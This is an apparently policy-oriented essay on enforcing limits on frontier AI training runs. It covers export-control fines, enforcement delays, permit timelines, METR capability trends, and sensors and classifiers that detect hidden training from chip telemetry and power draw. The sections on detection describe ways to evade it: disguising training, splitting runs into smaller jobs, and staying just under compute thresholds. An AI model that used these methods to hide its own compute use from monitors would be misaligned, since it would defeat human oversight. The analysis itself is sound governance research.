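
Fines against large companies can be slow. The hard drive maker Seagate sold about $1.1 billion worth of drives to the Chinese company Huawei between August 2020 and September 2021, without the licences that BIS said it needed. BIS fined Seagate $300 million in April 2023, 32 months after the first sales and 19 months after the last.

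Even a fine of $300 million can fail to deter a seller that doubts it will have to pay. At a profit margin of 15%, sales of $1.1 billion would earn $165 million, so the fine would deter the seller only if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 55%.

Punishing Cadence, which makes software and equipment for designing chips, took much longer. Between February 2015 and April 2021, the company supplied a Chinese military university that was under US export restrictions. In July 2025, more than four years after this conduct ended, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million.

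Neither case was about AI chips, and both involved companies with lawyers, complicated records and a settlement to negotiate. Criminal cases against smaller smugglers can move faster. Hao Global's scheme ran from October 2024 to May 2025, and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025, after the chips had left.

### Have the controls held Chinese developers back?

Several Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute than its leading rivals had. A month later, Justin Lin, then in charge of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could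 devote huge amounts to research.

Supply figures support developers' complaints about chip shortages, although developers who want more chips have a reason to complain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and those they rent abroad, with a wide range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The central estimate is roughly a seventh of the 20 million or so that the leading chip designers have produced.

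Chinese-made chips have not made up for the chips that export controls block. Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. They disagree with Huang, who has said that China is very close behind and who has a commercial interest in looser controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, largely because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory.

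Chinese models have trailed by much less than these figures might suggest. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that they had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, and the best Chinese models were still some months behind late that year. At the rate of progress in algorithms cited earlier, a developer can match a seven-month-old model with about 60% of the compute the original needed. A country with a seventh of the world's chips can probably supply that much compute by concentrating its chips on a few projects, and its developers can also learn from published research and the outputs of American models.

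The evidence suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese developers, but nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. Chinese companies have never faced a complete cutoff, because they could lawfully buy H20s for much of the period and rent better chips abroad. A delay of a few months could help a government that wants time to prepare, but it would be a failure for a rule meant to prevent a particular model from ever existing.

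### What carries over to rules on training

Export controls restrict only who holds chips, so their record shows how well a state can keep chips from a buyer, but not how well it can stop a training run by a company that already holds them lawfully.

Domestic rules may also be harder to evade than the leakage figures suggest. The final buyer of smuggled chips is usually in China, where American inspectors cannot enter and American courts cannot collect a fine. American authorities can reach the buildings, bank accounts and executives of a developer in the United States, which would also struggle to hide a site that uses as much electricity as a city. But if a small developer rented a few thousand chips through a middleman, the cloud company might have as much trouble identifying it as Nvidia had following chips through several resellers.

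Some problems would probably appear in any enforcement system. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under a performance limit, and a developer could likewise plan a run to finish just below a compute threshold. Closing one route can also push buyers to another. Smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 needed a licence, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. A developer that could not get permission to train at home might similarly rent chips abroad.

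The approvals for China also show that a licence is only as strict as the officials who grant it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four Chinese companies highlighted in a congressional report on the approvals are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties. Officials who license training runs would face similar pressure from developers, and from politicians who worry about falling behind. Such pressure can also weaken penalties, because prosecutors and regulators can decide not to bring a case.

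Governments could connect the two kinds of rule by making access to chips depend on how a company behaves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes letting only developers that accept oversight build up the large stocks of advanced chips that frontier training needs. These developers would have to notify the government before a large run, and might later need its approval. Similarly, a state could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its rules on AI development. To keep track of the chips, Belfield suggests giving each one a unique identity, recording every change of owner and auditing a random selection.

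Export-style controls would have some influence over training, but mainly through the chips a developer hopes to buy next. A company that already has enough chips could still train on them. Losing access to new chips would hurt it more each year as its competitors bought faster ones. The threat is therefore serious for a company with long-term plans, but much weaker for one that needs only a single training run.

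## How long does each kind of enforcement take?

Regulators have about three months to stop a frontier training run once it has started. US agencies that review mergers or drug trials usually decide within 30 days whether to object. Large fines against technology companies have taken from about a year to well over a decade.

### How long training runs last

Epoch AI has collected training times for many notable models. Six of them, including GPT-4 in 2023 and Grok 3 in February 2025, used more than 10^25 FLOP, and each took between 89 and 104 days to train. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so its developer must have used more and faster chips.

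Developers have published little about how long more recent runs took. If run lengths had kept growing from Grok 3's 90 days at the 1.4-fold annual rate given earlier, a frontier run would now take about five and a half months. Epoch AI expects runs to reach their natural limit of roughly nine months around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. But the six largest runs show no clear growth in length, and a developer with enough chips can finish much sooner, so 90 days is still a sensible example.

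The length of a training run is a poor guide to how much compute it uses. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a small model whose pre-training took about 23 days on up to 512 chips. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. Grok 3 took equally long but used about 50 times as much compute. The two smaller runs were both below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

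If runs above 10^26 FLOP had been banned, Grok 3's training run would have passed the limit on about day 26, assuming a steady pace, leaving 64 days to detect the violation and halt the run.

### How long punishment takes

Before a company pays a fine, the authorities have to find out about the violation, investigate it, bring a case and win, often more than once. A settlement can shorten this process. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in March 2018 that it was investigating Facebook's handling of user data, and 16 months later Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

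Cases that companies fight take much longer. In November 2010, the European Commission began investigating whether Google favoured its own shopping service in search results. It fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017, and Google lost its final appeal in September 2024, almost 14 years after the investigation began. The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over its dominance in search. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025.

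Sometimes the company wins in the end. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009 over its dealings with computer makers. An EU court annulled the fine in January 2022, and the EU's highest court upheld that ruling in October 2024.

A case about a compute threshold might move faster than a competition case. Competition authorities have to work out how a company's conduct affected a whole market, while a regulator enforcing a threshold would mainly need to establish how many operations the training run performed and whether the developer had permission. Even so, Seagate's fine for selling hard drives without export licences, a fairly similar offence, came 32 months after the first sales. A developer near the threshold could also dispute the count.

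Authorities can issue an emergency order much faster than a fine. In March 2023, ten days after a leak from ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It did not announce its €15 million fine until December 2024.

### How delay weakens a fine

A company that expects to pay a fine in five years can invest the money until then. If it earns a return r each year, a fine f that it pays after T years costs it only f / (1 + r)^T in today's money. The condition for deterrence becomes

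p × f / (1 + r)^T > g

where p is still the probability of punishment and g is the gain from breaking the rule, in today's money. Suppose again that a forbidden run is worth $500 million to its developer and that the state punishes half of all violations. If the developer had to pay immediately, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion. The table shows how the necessary fine grows with delay. Both rates of return are assumptions, with 10% standing for an established company and 25% for a young one whose investors expect fast growth.

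| Years until the developer pays | Fine needed at a 10% return | Fine needed at a 25% return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1.10 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 3 | $1.33 billion | $1.95 billion |
| 5 | $1.61 billion | $3.05 billion |
| 10 | $2.59 billion | $9.31 billion |

Delay also makes it less likely that the developer will ever pay. The legislature may repeal the law, a new government may drop the case, or the company may run out of money. If there is a 20% chance each year of one of these happening, the fine needed after five years, assuming a 10% return, rises from $1.61 billion to about $4.9 billion.

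Legislators can offset part of the loss by adding interest to fines or basing them on the company's size when they are due. The maximum fine under the EU AI Act depends on turnover in the previous financial year. If a company's turnover grows by 25% a year, the resulting growth in the maximum cancels out the effect of a 25% discount rate. The $1 million maximum in California's SB 53 stays the same however long the case takes.

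### How long permission takes

Review periods in other fields range from weeks to years.

| System | Usual wait | If the regulator does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large US mergers | 30 days | The companies can complete the merger |
| First human trials of a new drug in the US | 30 days | The trial can begin |
| Large EU mergers | 25 working days, or at least 90 more for an in-depth review | The merger counts as approved |
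| US nuclear power plants | Years | Construction cannot begin |

The 30-day reviews are short because agencies mainly use them to pick out the cases that need a closer look. US agencies let most mergers through without asking for more information. When they do ask, the companies normally have to wait until 30 days after both have supplied it, and the whole review can take a year or more. The Food and Drug Administration can put a drug trial on hold if it finds a safety problem, and the hold lasts until the agency is satisfied.

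Nuclear regulators must be satisfied with an application before they approve it, which can take years. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence to build and operate them in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. An AI developer could complete fifteen consecutive 90-day training runs in that time. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set an 18-month limit on such decisions.

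How long a training permit would take depends on what the developer has to show. Officials could probably check a developer's identity, its compute estimate and its plans for protecting the weights within 30 days. They could not test the model, because it would not exist yet. If the law required convincing evidence that the finished model would be safe, a review could take much longer, since there is no settled way to provide such evidence.

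### One 90-day run under each approach

Suppose a developer plans to use 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 50% utilisation. The run would perform about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the law requires permission for any run above 10^26 FLOP. The table shows what would happen if the state required a permit, a cloud company monitored the chips, or the state relied on a fine. Day 0 is the planned start of the run.

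| Approach | Day | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permit | −30 | Developer applies | Assumed |
| Permit | 0 | Regulator refuses and the run does not start | Assumed 30-day review |
| Cloud monitoring | 6 | Company sees that the customer has used 25% of the threshold | Calculated |
| Cloud monitoring | 13 | Company suspends the account at about 55% of the threshold | Assumed week for questions |
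| Fine | 23 | Run passes 10^26 FLOP | Calculated |
| Fine | 90 | Run ends and the developer has the weights | Assumed length of run |
| Fine | 180 | Regulator learns of the run | Assumed |
| Fine | 545 | Regulator brings a case | Assumed one-year investigation |
| Fine | 1,275 | Court imposes a fine | Assumed two years in court |
| Fine | 1,823 | Developer loses its appeal and pays | Assumed 18-month appeal |

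The developer pays five years after starting the run, which is much less time than the Google shopping case took. Even if the regulator noticed the violation on day 23, it would have only 67 days to finish the case before the weights were complete.

More chips make these deadlines tighter. If one run could use all of Colossus 2, the site equal to 1.5 million H100s, it would finish in about six days at the same utilisation. The first warning would come after about nine hours, and a week of questions would last longer than the run itself. A permit review would still take 30 days, but it would end before the run began, so a faster run would not leave less time for it.

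The permit row depends on the developer applying for a permit, or on someone refusing it chips if it doesn't. Otherwise, the developer can start training anyway, and the state has to rely on a fine afterwards.

### What a year's delay means

AI capabilities are improving so fast that a model can lose its importance before a case about it ends. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this progress using a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow roughly tenfold in a year.

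METR's earlier estimates of the doubling time were longer. Its original dataset, from March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for the period since 2023.

| Doubling time | Rise during a 30-day review | Rise during a 90-day run | Rise in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 10% | 34% | 3.3-fold |
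| 131 days | 17% | 61% | 6.9-fold |
| 3.6 months | 21% | 77% | 10-fold |

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Another tenfold rise would take them to about 270 hours, or almost seven 40-hour weeks of a skilled person's work. If a court ordered a developer to delete a frontier model a year after training, that model's time horizon would probably be about a tenth of the latest models'. The developer could have used the model throughout that year, including to help build its successor.

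The doubling time looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error either way in the 3.6-month figure would put the yearly rise between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The time horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3. METR's January dataset had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

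A tenfold rise also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from tasks that take humans 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, each doubling of human time added a fairly steady amount of difficulty. Current models are well past that range, so this matters more for comparisons with early models than for the next tenfold rise.

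Results on test tasks may still overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's data using other test scores. For the length of task that models complete with 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than such projections implied. Models' ability to do practical work might therefore change less than tenfold during a year's delay, but a year is still a long time in this field.

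### Using a control and building one

A cloud company can suspend an account almost immediately. Chips that need a digital licence could also stop a run quickly, but nobody has built them yet.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would need about 4 more years to spread widely enough. If work had begun in December 2026, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. At the current pace, time horizons would double at least 18 times before then, and no one can confidently extrapolate the trend that far.

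The wait might be shorter for a rule that covers only the largest runs, because frontier developers tend to buy new chips early. But they could keep their old chips, or stock up on them before the rule took effect. These controls are practical partly because so few companies make advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this may change at about the time the controls are ready.

Some limits need no new hardware. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government could slow frontier development now with "little setup time", though preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. Their simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. That requirement is easier to check than a complicated division between permitted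 and forbidden research.

Their next option would reserve, for example, at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. To check this, auditors would need extensive access inside the companies. Another option is a deployment lag like SB 27's, perhaps nine months long. If time horizons keep growing at METR's current rate, the models that companies could still use to automate AI research would have about a sixth of the time horizon of the latest models. A limit on the risk itself, which independent assessors would judge, comes last because it needs the most preparation.

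Penalties take time to set up too. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California's SB 27 would introduce its limits much faster, but independent checks would start 18 months later. The US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies gave existing operators only 90 days to get a licence. An agency that already has legal powers can act much faster than a legislature that has to create them.

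### What waiting costs lawful developers

If 100,000 chips similar to the H100 stood idle during a 30-day review, the idle time would cost between $108 million and $216 million. This assumes a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, the range used in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

During a review, a developer could often use its chips for something else. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12% and 23%. Most of the rest went on experiments and other research, which could continue during a review. A company with customers could also use the chips to serve them. Finding another use is harder for a small developer that has rented a cluster for one run,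 unless it can apply before the rental begins.

Developers could avoid most of the delay by applying for a permit early, because large runs take months to prepare. But plans change, and Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips partway through a run with some engineering work. A developer that did this would have to apply again if its permit fixed the number of chips, but not if the permit only capped total FLOP.

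Falling behind competitors could hurt a developer more than the cost of the chips. Time horizons are growing by 21% a month, so a developer that waits 30 days while its rivals continue falls noticeably behind. The disadvantage is much smaller if every frontier developer faces the same review, though foreign rivals may not have to wait.

Automatic approval limits delays by letting the developer start if the regulator misses its deadline. It protects developers from officials who are slow or who want to block a run without giving a reason. But a regulator with too few staff could approve a dangerous run by failing to read the application in time. Developers could make this more likely by submitting many applications at once or incomplete information, so the review period should start only when an application is complete.

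Under US merger law, the authorities can still sue after the waiting period ends. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 to undo the purchase, and lost in November 2025. A regulator that changed its mind about a training run would face an even harder task if the developer had already released the weights.

The law could therefore set different defaults for different runs. Smaller ones could go ahead after 30 days unless the regulator objected, as drug trials do. The very largest could need explicit approval, and their developers could ask a court to force a decision if the regulator missed its deadline. Those developers would have to wait out any further delay, but no run would be approved just because an overworked office had failed to review it in time.

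## How many lawful runs would be blocked, and how many unlawful ones missed?

Any system for enforcing limits on training runs will sometimes flag or block a lawful run (a false positive) or miss an unlawful one (a false negative). No country has published error rates for such a system, but in 2026 researchers measured how well various sensors can recognise AI training. Their figures suggest that a regulator that screened every job on a country's AI chips would get more false alarms than it could handle, but that it could check each alarm by hand if it screened only the largest jobs.

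### How the two mistakes differ

A mistaken block hurts the developer from the first day, since its chips stand idle or do less valuable work while it argues with the regulator. A mistaken fine comes only after an investigation and usually a hearing, and the developer can keep training in the meantime. Officials also have better evidence by then, because they can examine logs and chip-hours instead of relying on a forecast of the run's size. Fines can still discourage lawful work, because a developer may stay well below a threshold to avoid an accusation.

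When a regulator misses an unlawful run, the harm falls mostly on people other than the developer, and a later fine does not recall the weights. The regulator can usually correct a mistaken block by letting the run start late, though the delay does some harm.

### What the 95% figure measured

Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that sort computing jobs into categories, have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Ansari takes the figure from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which cites an experiment in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), but that experiment tested something else.

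*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the data. The team ran 3,430 AI training jobs on a cluster of Nvidia V100s, a much older chip than the H100, and labelled each job with the type of neural network it used. There were ten basic designs, or 26 counting variants. The classifier had to identify the network from seven quantities the chips recorded, including memory use, temperature and power. Tang and colleagues' best method got 93% right using one minute of each recording. Weiss and colleagues passed 95% by summarising the whole recording.

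Every labelled job was AI training, so the 95% doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake other work for training. Weiss and colleagues also appear to have split their data by chip rather than by job. Many jobs used several chips, so recordings of the same job could be in both the classifier's training and test data, which would make the task easier.

Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are more varied than such experiments, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a cloud company reports the results to a regulator.

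### Newer measurements

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a classifier could tell training from other work by reading a chip's built-in counters once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, including training, inference, scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The classifier recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

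These rates apply to 30-second stretches of work. A job that lasts a day contains 2,880 of them, so a lawful job would be flagged about 88 times if the errors were spread evenly. A regulator could act only on persistent flags, but this would help less if the errors were concentrated in a few lawful jobs that look like training all day.

The owner of a chip controls the software that reports its counters, so other researchers have measured the chip's power use from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200. Their classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy using 930 five-second recordings, even for AI models it had not seen. Training is recognisable mainly by a brief drop in power when the chip updates the model's weights.

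Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the training, with a false positive rate of 0.6% when the chip was generating text and 0.1% when it was idle. When run continuously, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

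The method also needs a complete record of permitted work. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of the record, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A company that launched a new, lawful service might also set off constant alarms until inspectors added it to the record.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave false alarm rates for detecting training from power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since estimated them for a whole building, using simulated data. In a large run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which creates a rhythm in the building's power draw. A meter can detect this rhythm if it takes at least two readings a second. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, the method found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of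 readings. A stricter test, applied over a whole day, raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

The method may be less accurate in real data centers. It detects a rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that some lawful work, such as processing a large batch of requests for an existing model, has a similar one. Disguising the training also lowered detection rates in three of these four newer studies, although disguise usually slows the training or requires extra compute. The exception was Kimpson and colleagues' check of declared work, which detected disguised training as reliably as other training.

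### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a country's data centres run 100,000 jobs, of which 10 are prohibited training runs. A classifier flags 95% of the prohibited runs and clears 95% of the lawful jobs. It would then flag 9 or 10 prohibited runs and about 5,000 of the 99,990 lawful jobs, so only about one in 530 flagged jobs would be prohibited.

In general, the share of alarms that are right is

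s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the share of prohibited jobs that the classifier flags, f is the share of lawful jobs that it flags, and b is the share of all jobs that are prohibited. When b is tiny, the lawful jobs swamp the result even if f is small. The table applies the newer error rates to the same 100,000 jobs, treating each job as if the classifier judged it once.

| Error rates | Prohibited jobs found | Lawful jobs flagged | Alarms for each prohibited job found |
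| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% found, 5% false positives | 9.5 | 5,000 | 530 |
| Rahman and Tajdari: 98.9%, 3.06% | 9.9 | 3,060 | 310 |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated: 96%, 1% | 9.6 | 1,000 | 105 |
| Kimpson, one chip: 99.9%, 0.6% | 10 | 600 | 61 |

Ignoring small jobs helps far more than better sensors do. A job on a single H100 would need more than 6,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Cloud companies can use their billing records to rule out such jobs without a classifier.

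Most jobs are small. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of one cluster, users requested a single chip for 95% of jobs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that more than 90% of jobs on two AI research clusters needed less than one server and together used under 10% of the chip time, but jobs on 256 or more chips used 66% of the time on one cluster and 52% on the other. *SAKURAONE* (2026) found the same pattern on a cluster used for developing language models.

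If all 10 prohibited runs are among the largest jobs, the original 95% classifier gives these results:

| Jobs screened | Prohibited jobs found | Lawful jobs flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100,000 | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Largest 1,000 | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
| Largest 100 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |

To get as few false alarms without the filter, the classifier would need a false positive rate of 0.0045% across all 100,000 jobs, far below any rate in these studies. But a developer may evade the filter by splitting a run into smaller jobs under different names, so the regulator has to add up the jobs that belong to one customer.

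### Training a model is usually lawful

Even a detector that identified training runs perfectly would flag lawful runs as well as unlawful ones. Suppose 60 of the 100 largest jobs are training runs, and 10 of those lack a permit they need. The detector would flag all 60, including the 50 lawful ones. To tell lawful runs from unlawful ones, officials need to know how much compute each run will use in total, who is behind it, and whether that developer has a permit.

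Sensors don't help much with these questions. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only weakly constrain estimates of how much computation took place. Chip-hours are more useful, because a customer's total is an upper limit on the size of any single run. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies also ask large customers about their plans, compare the answers with the classifier's results, and investigate any mismatch or uncertain result.

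A detector's usefulness therefore depends on the rule. If a government ordered certain data centres to do nothing but serve customers, as in the simplest pause described earlier, any large training run there would be a violation. If the rule limited research but allowed safety work, as California's SB 27 would, a power meter's readings might be the same for both.

A regulator can misjudge runs near a compute threshold because its estimates of compute are imprecise. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and estimates can be up to 30% too high or too low. If the regulator acts only on estimates above 1.3 × 10^26, it will never stop a lawful run, but it could miss unlawful runs of up to about 1.9 × 10^26. If it acts on any estimate of at least 0.7 × 10^26, it will catch every unlawful run, but it might block lawful runs as small as about 0.54 × 10^26. The higher cut-off suits fines, which the state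 can impose later, when it has better records. A regulator that cares most about preventing unlawful runs would choose a cut-off closer to the lower one.

### A threshold can be wrong in both directions

Even when a run is correctly judged lawful or unlawful, the rule itself may be a poor guide to danger. A compute threshold catches large models that turn out to be harmless and lets through small ones that are dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* acknowledges both problems and recommends pairing any threshold with a way to update it.

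Two trends make a fixed threshold worse with time. Ansari estimates that frontier training compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a developer whose largest run used a quarter of the permitted compute would reach the limit in a year, even if models trained with that much compute had proved safe by then. Algorithms are also improving, and at the rate given earlier, in about two and a half years a developer could use 10^25 FLOP, far below the limit, to match a model that takes 10^26 today.

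A higher threshold covers fewer harmless large models but misses more of the dangerous small ones, and a lower threshold does the reverse. Ansari cites Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, and reviewing it regularly. The AI Act allows changes but contains no formula for making them.

Legislators can reduce one kind of mistake at a time by adding conditions. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 applied to models above 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million. The cost condition would have spared some cheaper runs, and more of them each year as chips improved. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. A limit on new training runs alone would have missed these models. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data may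 be dangerous at a smaller scale, and Executive Order 14110 had separate reporting rules for them.

Permits and fines share this weakness if they use the same threshold. Liability for actual harm avoids it, but applies only after the harm has occurred.

### A comparison with firearm background checks

The United States already runs a huge permission system for gun sales. A licensed dealer submits the buyer's details, and the FBI or a state agency searches for criminal convictions and other records that would make the sale illegal. Most checks take minutes. The FBI refuses between 1% and 2% of the buyers it checks.

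Some refusals are mistakes, often because the buyer shares a name with someone else or because a court never recorded how a case ended. Buyers can appeal, and the number who succeed is a minimum for the number of wrongful refusals. The true number is probably higher, because some people don't bother to appeal. Appeals also draw on the same staff as new checks. When gun sales surged in late 2015, the FBI moved examiners from appeals to new checks, and thousands of people had to wait.

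The opposite mistake can happen when the FBI runs out of time, because federal law lets a dealer complete the sale if no answer has come after three business days. In 2015, Dylann Roof bought a pistol this way and used it to kill nine people at a church in Charleston. The FBI later admitted that a complete check would have stopped the sale. In a typical year, the FBI finds several thousand buyers who should not have received their guns, and asks another agency to recover the weapons.

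A training permit would be harder to get right than a gun check in some ways. A gun check relies mostly on facts about the past, while a permit depends on a forecast of what a developer will do. Agents can also take back a gun, but they can't be sure of finding every copy of a model's weights. But the FBI handles millions of checks a year, while a regulator of frontier training might have only a few dozen applications and could spend weeks of staff time on each.

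### Comparing safeguards

Most safeguards against one mistake make the other more likely, or cost time.

| Safeguard | Mistaken blocks | Missed runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal | Corrects some of them, after a delay | Little effect, unless runs continue during the appeal |
| Provisional permission | Makes them cheaper, because work can start | Adds some risk if the final review is late |
| Human review of alarms | Removes many before anyone acts | Adds some, when reviewers dismiss a correct alarm |
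| Higher standard of proof | Fewer | More |

Human review works only if there are few alarms. If each takes a day to investigate, 5,000 alarms would keep about 20 people busy for a year, whereas the 14 from the largest 100 jobs would take one person less than three weeks. If the reviewers are also right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, review would cut the expected number of false alarms from 4.5 to about 0.2 but raise the expected number of missed unlawful runs from 0.5 to about 1.

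Officials could give a developer provisional permission to start at once but require a full permit before the run reached half the threshold. With 100,000 H100s and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they would have about 12 days to decide. If they refused, the developer would have a partly trained model still below the threshold. This arrangement requires someone, such as a cloud company, who can stop the run on time.

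The right standard of proof depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a mistaken block costs a developer $200 million, and a missed run causes $2 billion of harm on average. If p is the probability that the run is unlawful, blocking it is worthwhile when

p × $2 billion > (1 − p) × $200 million

which is true when p is above about 9%. A one-week hold costing $50 million would be justified at about 2.4%, provided that officials could settle the question within the week. An alarm from the largest 1,000 jobs, with its 16% chance of being right, would pass both tests, but an alarm from all 100,000 jobs would pass neither. Civil courts usually ask whether a violation is more likely than not, and criminal courts demand much more, so whether the law would let an agency act on a 9% chance is a separate question.

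Designers of on-chip controls could also prevent the regulator from ever blocking certain uses. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules for FlexHEG, as well as a rule for small users that would limit only how many chips they could link together. A mistake about frontier training would then be less likely to stop a hospital or a university from using its chips.

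Missed runs are the hardest mistakes to count, because nobody complains about them. Kimpson suggests testing a monitor with work that the inspectors know to be training. A working monitor flagged all of it, while one that had failed with no obvious sign flagged 0.17%. A regulator could run such tests unannounced at the sites it monitors. If the monitors caught all of 60 realistic test runs, the regulator could be about 95% confident that they were missing fewer than 5% of runs of that kind.

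## Can a court or a government order stop a run, and may the law require permission first?

American courts can use an injunction to forbid a training run, even though no law requires developers to have a licence. In 2026, four nonprofits, Florida and a group of eight other states asked courts for injunctions that would restrict AI development. A president might also try to halt a run with emergency powers, though Congress wrote none of them for this purpose.

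### How an injunction works

An injunction resembles both kinds of enforcement. A court can issue it before a run begins, but the developer keeps its chips and can still disobey. The court punishes disobedience afterwards, as contempt.

Someone also has to ask for the order and show legal grounds for it. Courts don't look for dangerous runs themselves, so a plaintiff has to learn of a run in time.

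How well the order works depends on the penalty for disobeying it. Federal judges can impose a daily fine until a company complies, and can jail executives who defy them. The penalties in California's Unfair Competition Law are much weaker. Anyone who intentionally breaks an injunction under that law owes up to $6,000 per violation, with each day counting separately, and only public prosecutors can collect the money. A violation lasting through a 90-day run would cost at most $540,000, about a thousandth of the $500 million gain in the earlier examples. The judge could add short jail terms for contempt, which executives would probably fear more than the fine.

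A federal court's injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps the developer break it. A cloud company that knew about the order would therefore have to stop providing chips for the run. But if the developer trained in its own data centre, the court would depend on the developer and its staff to obey.

### The San Francisco lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices and lets a court forbid practices that a company only proposes to engage in.

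The nonprofits object to five practices, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists from the complaint:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
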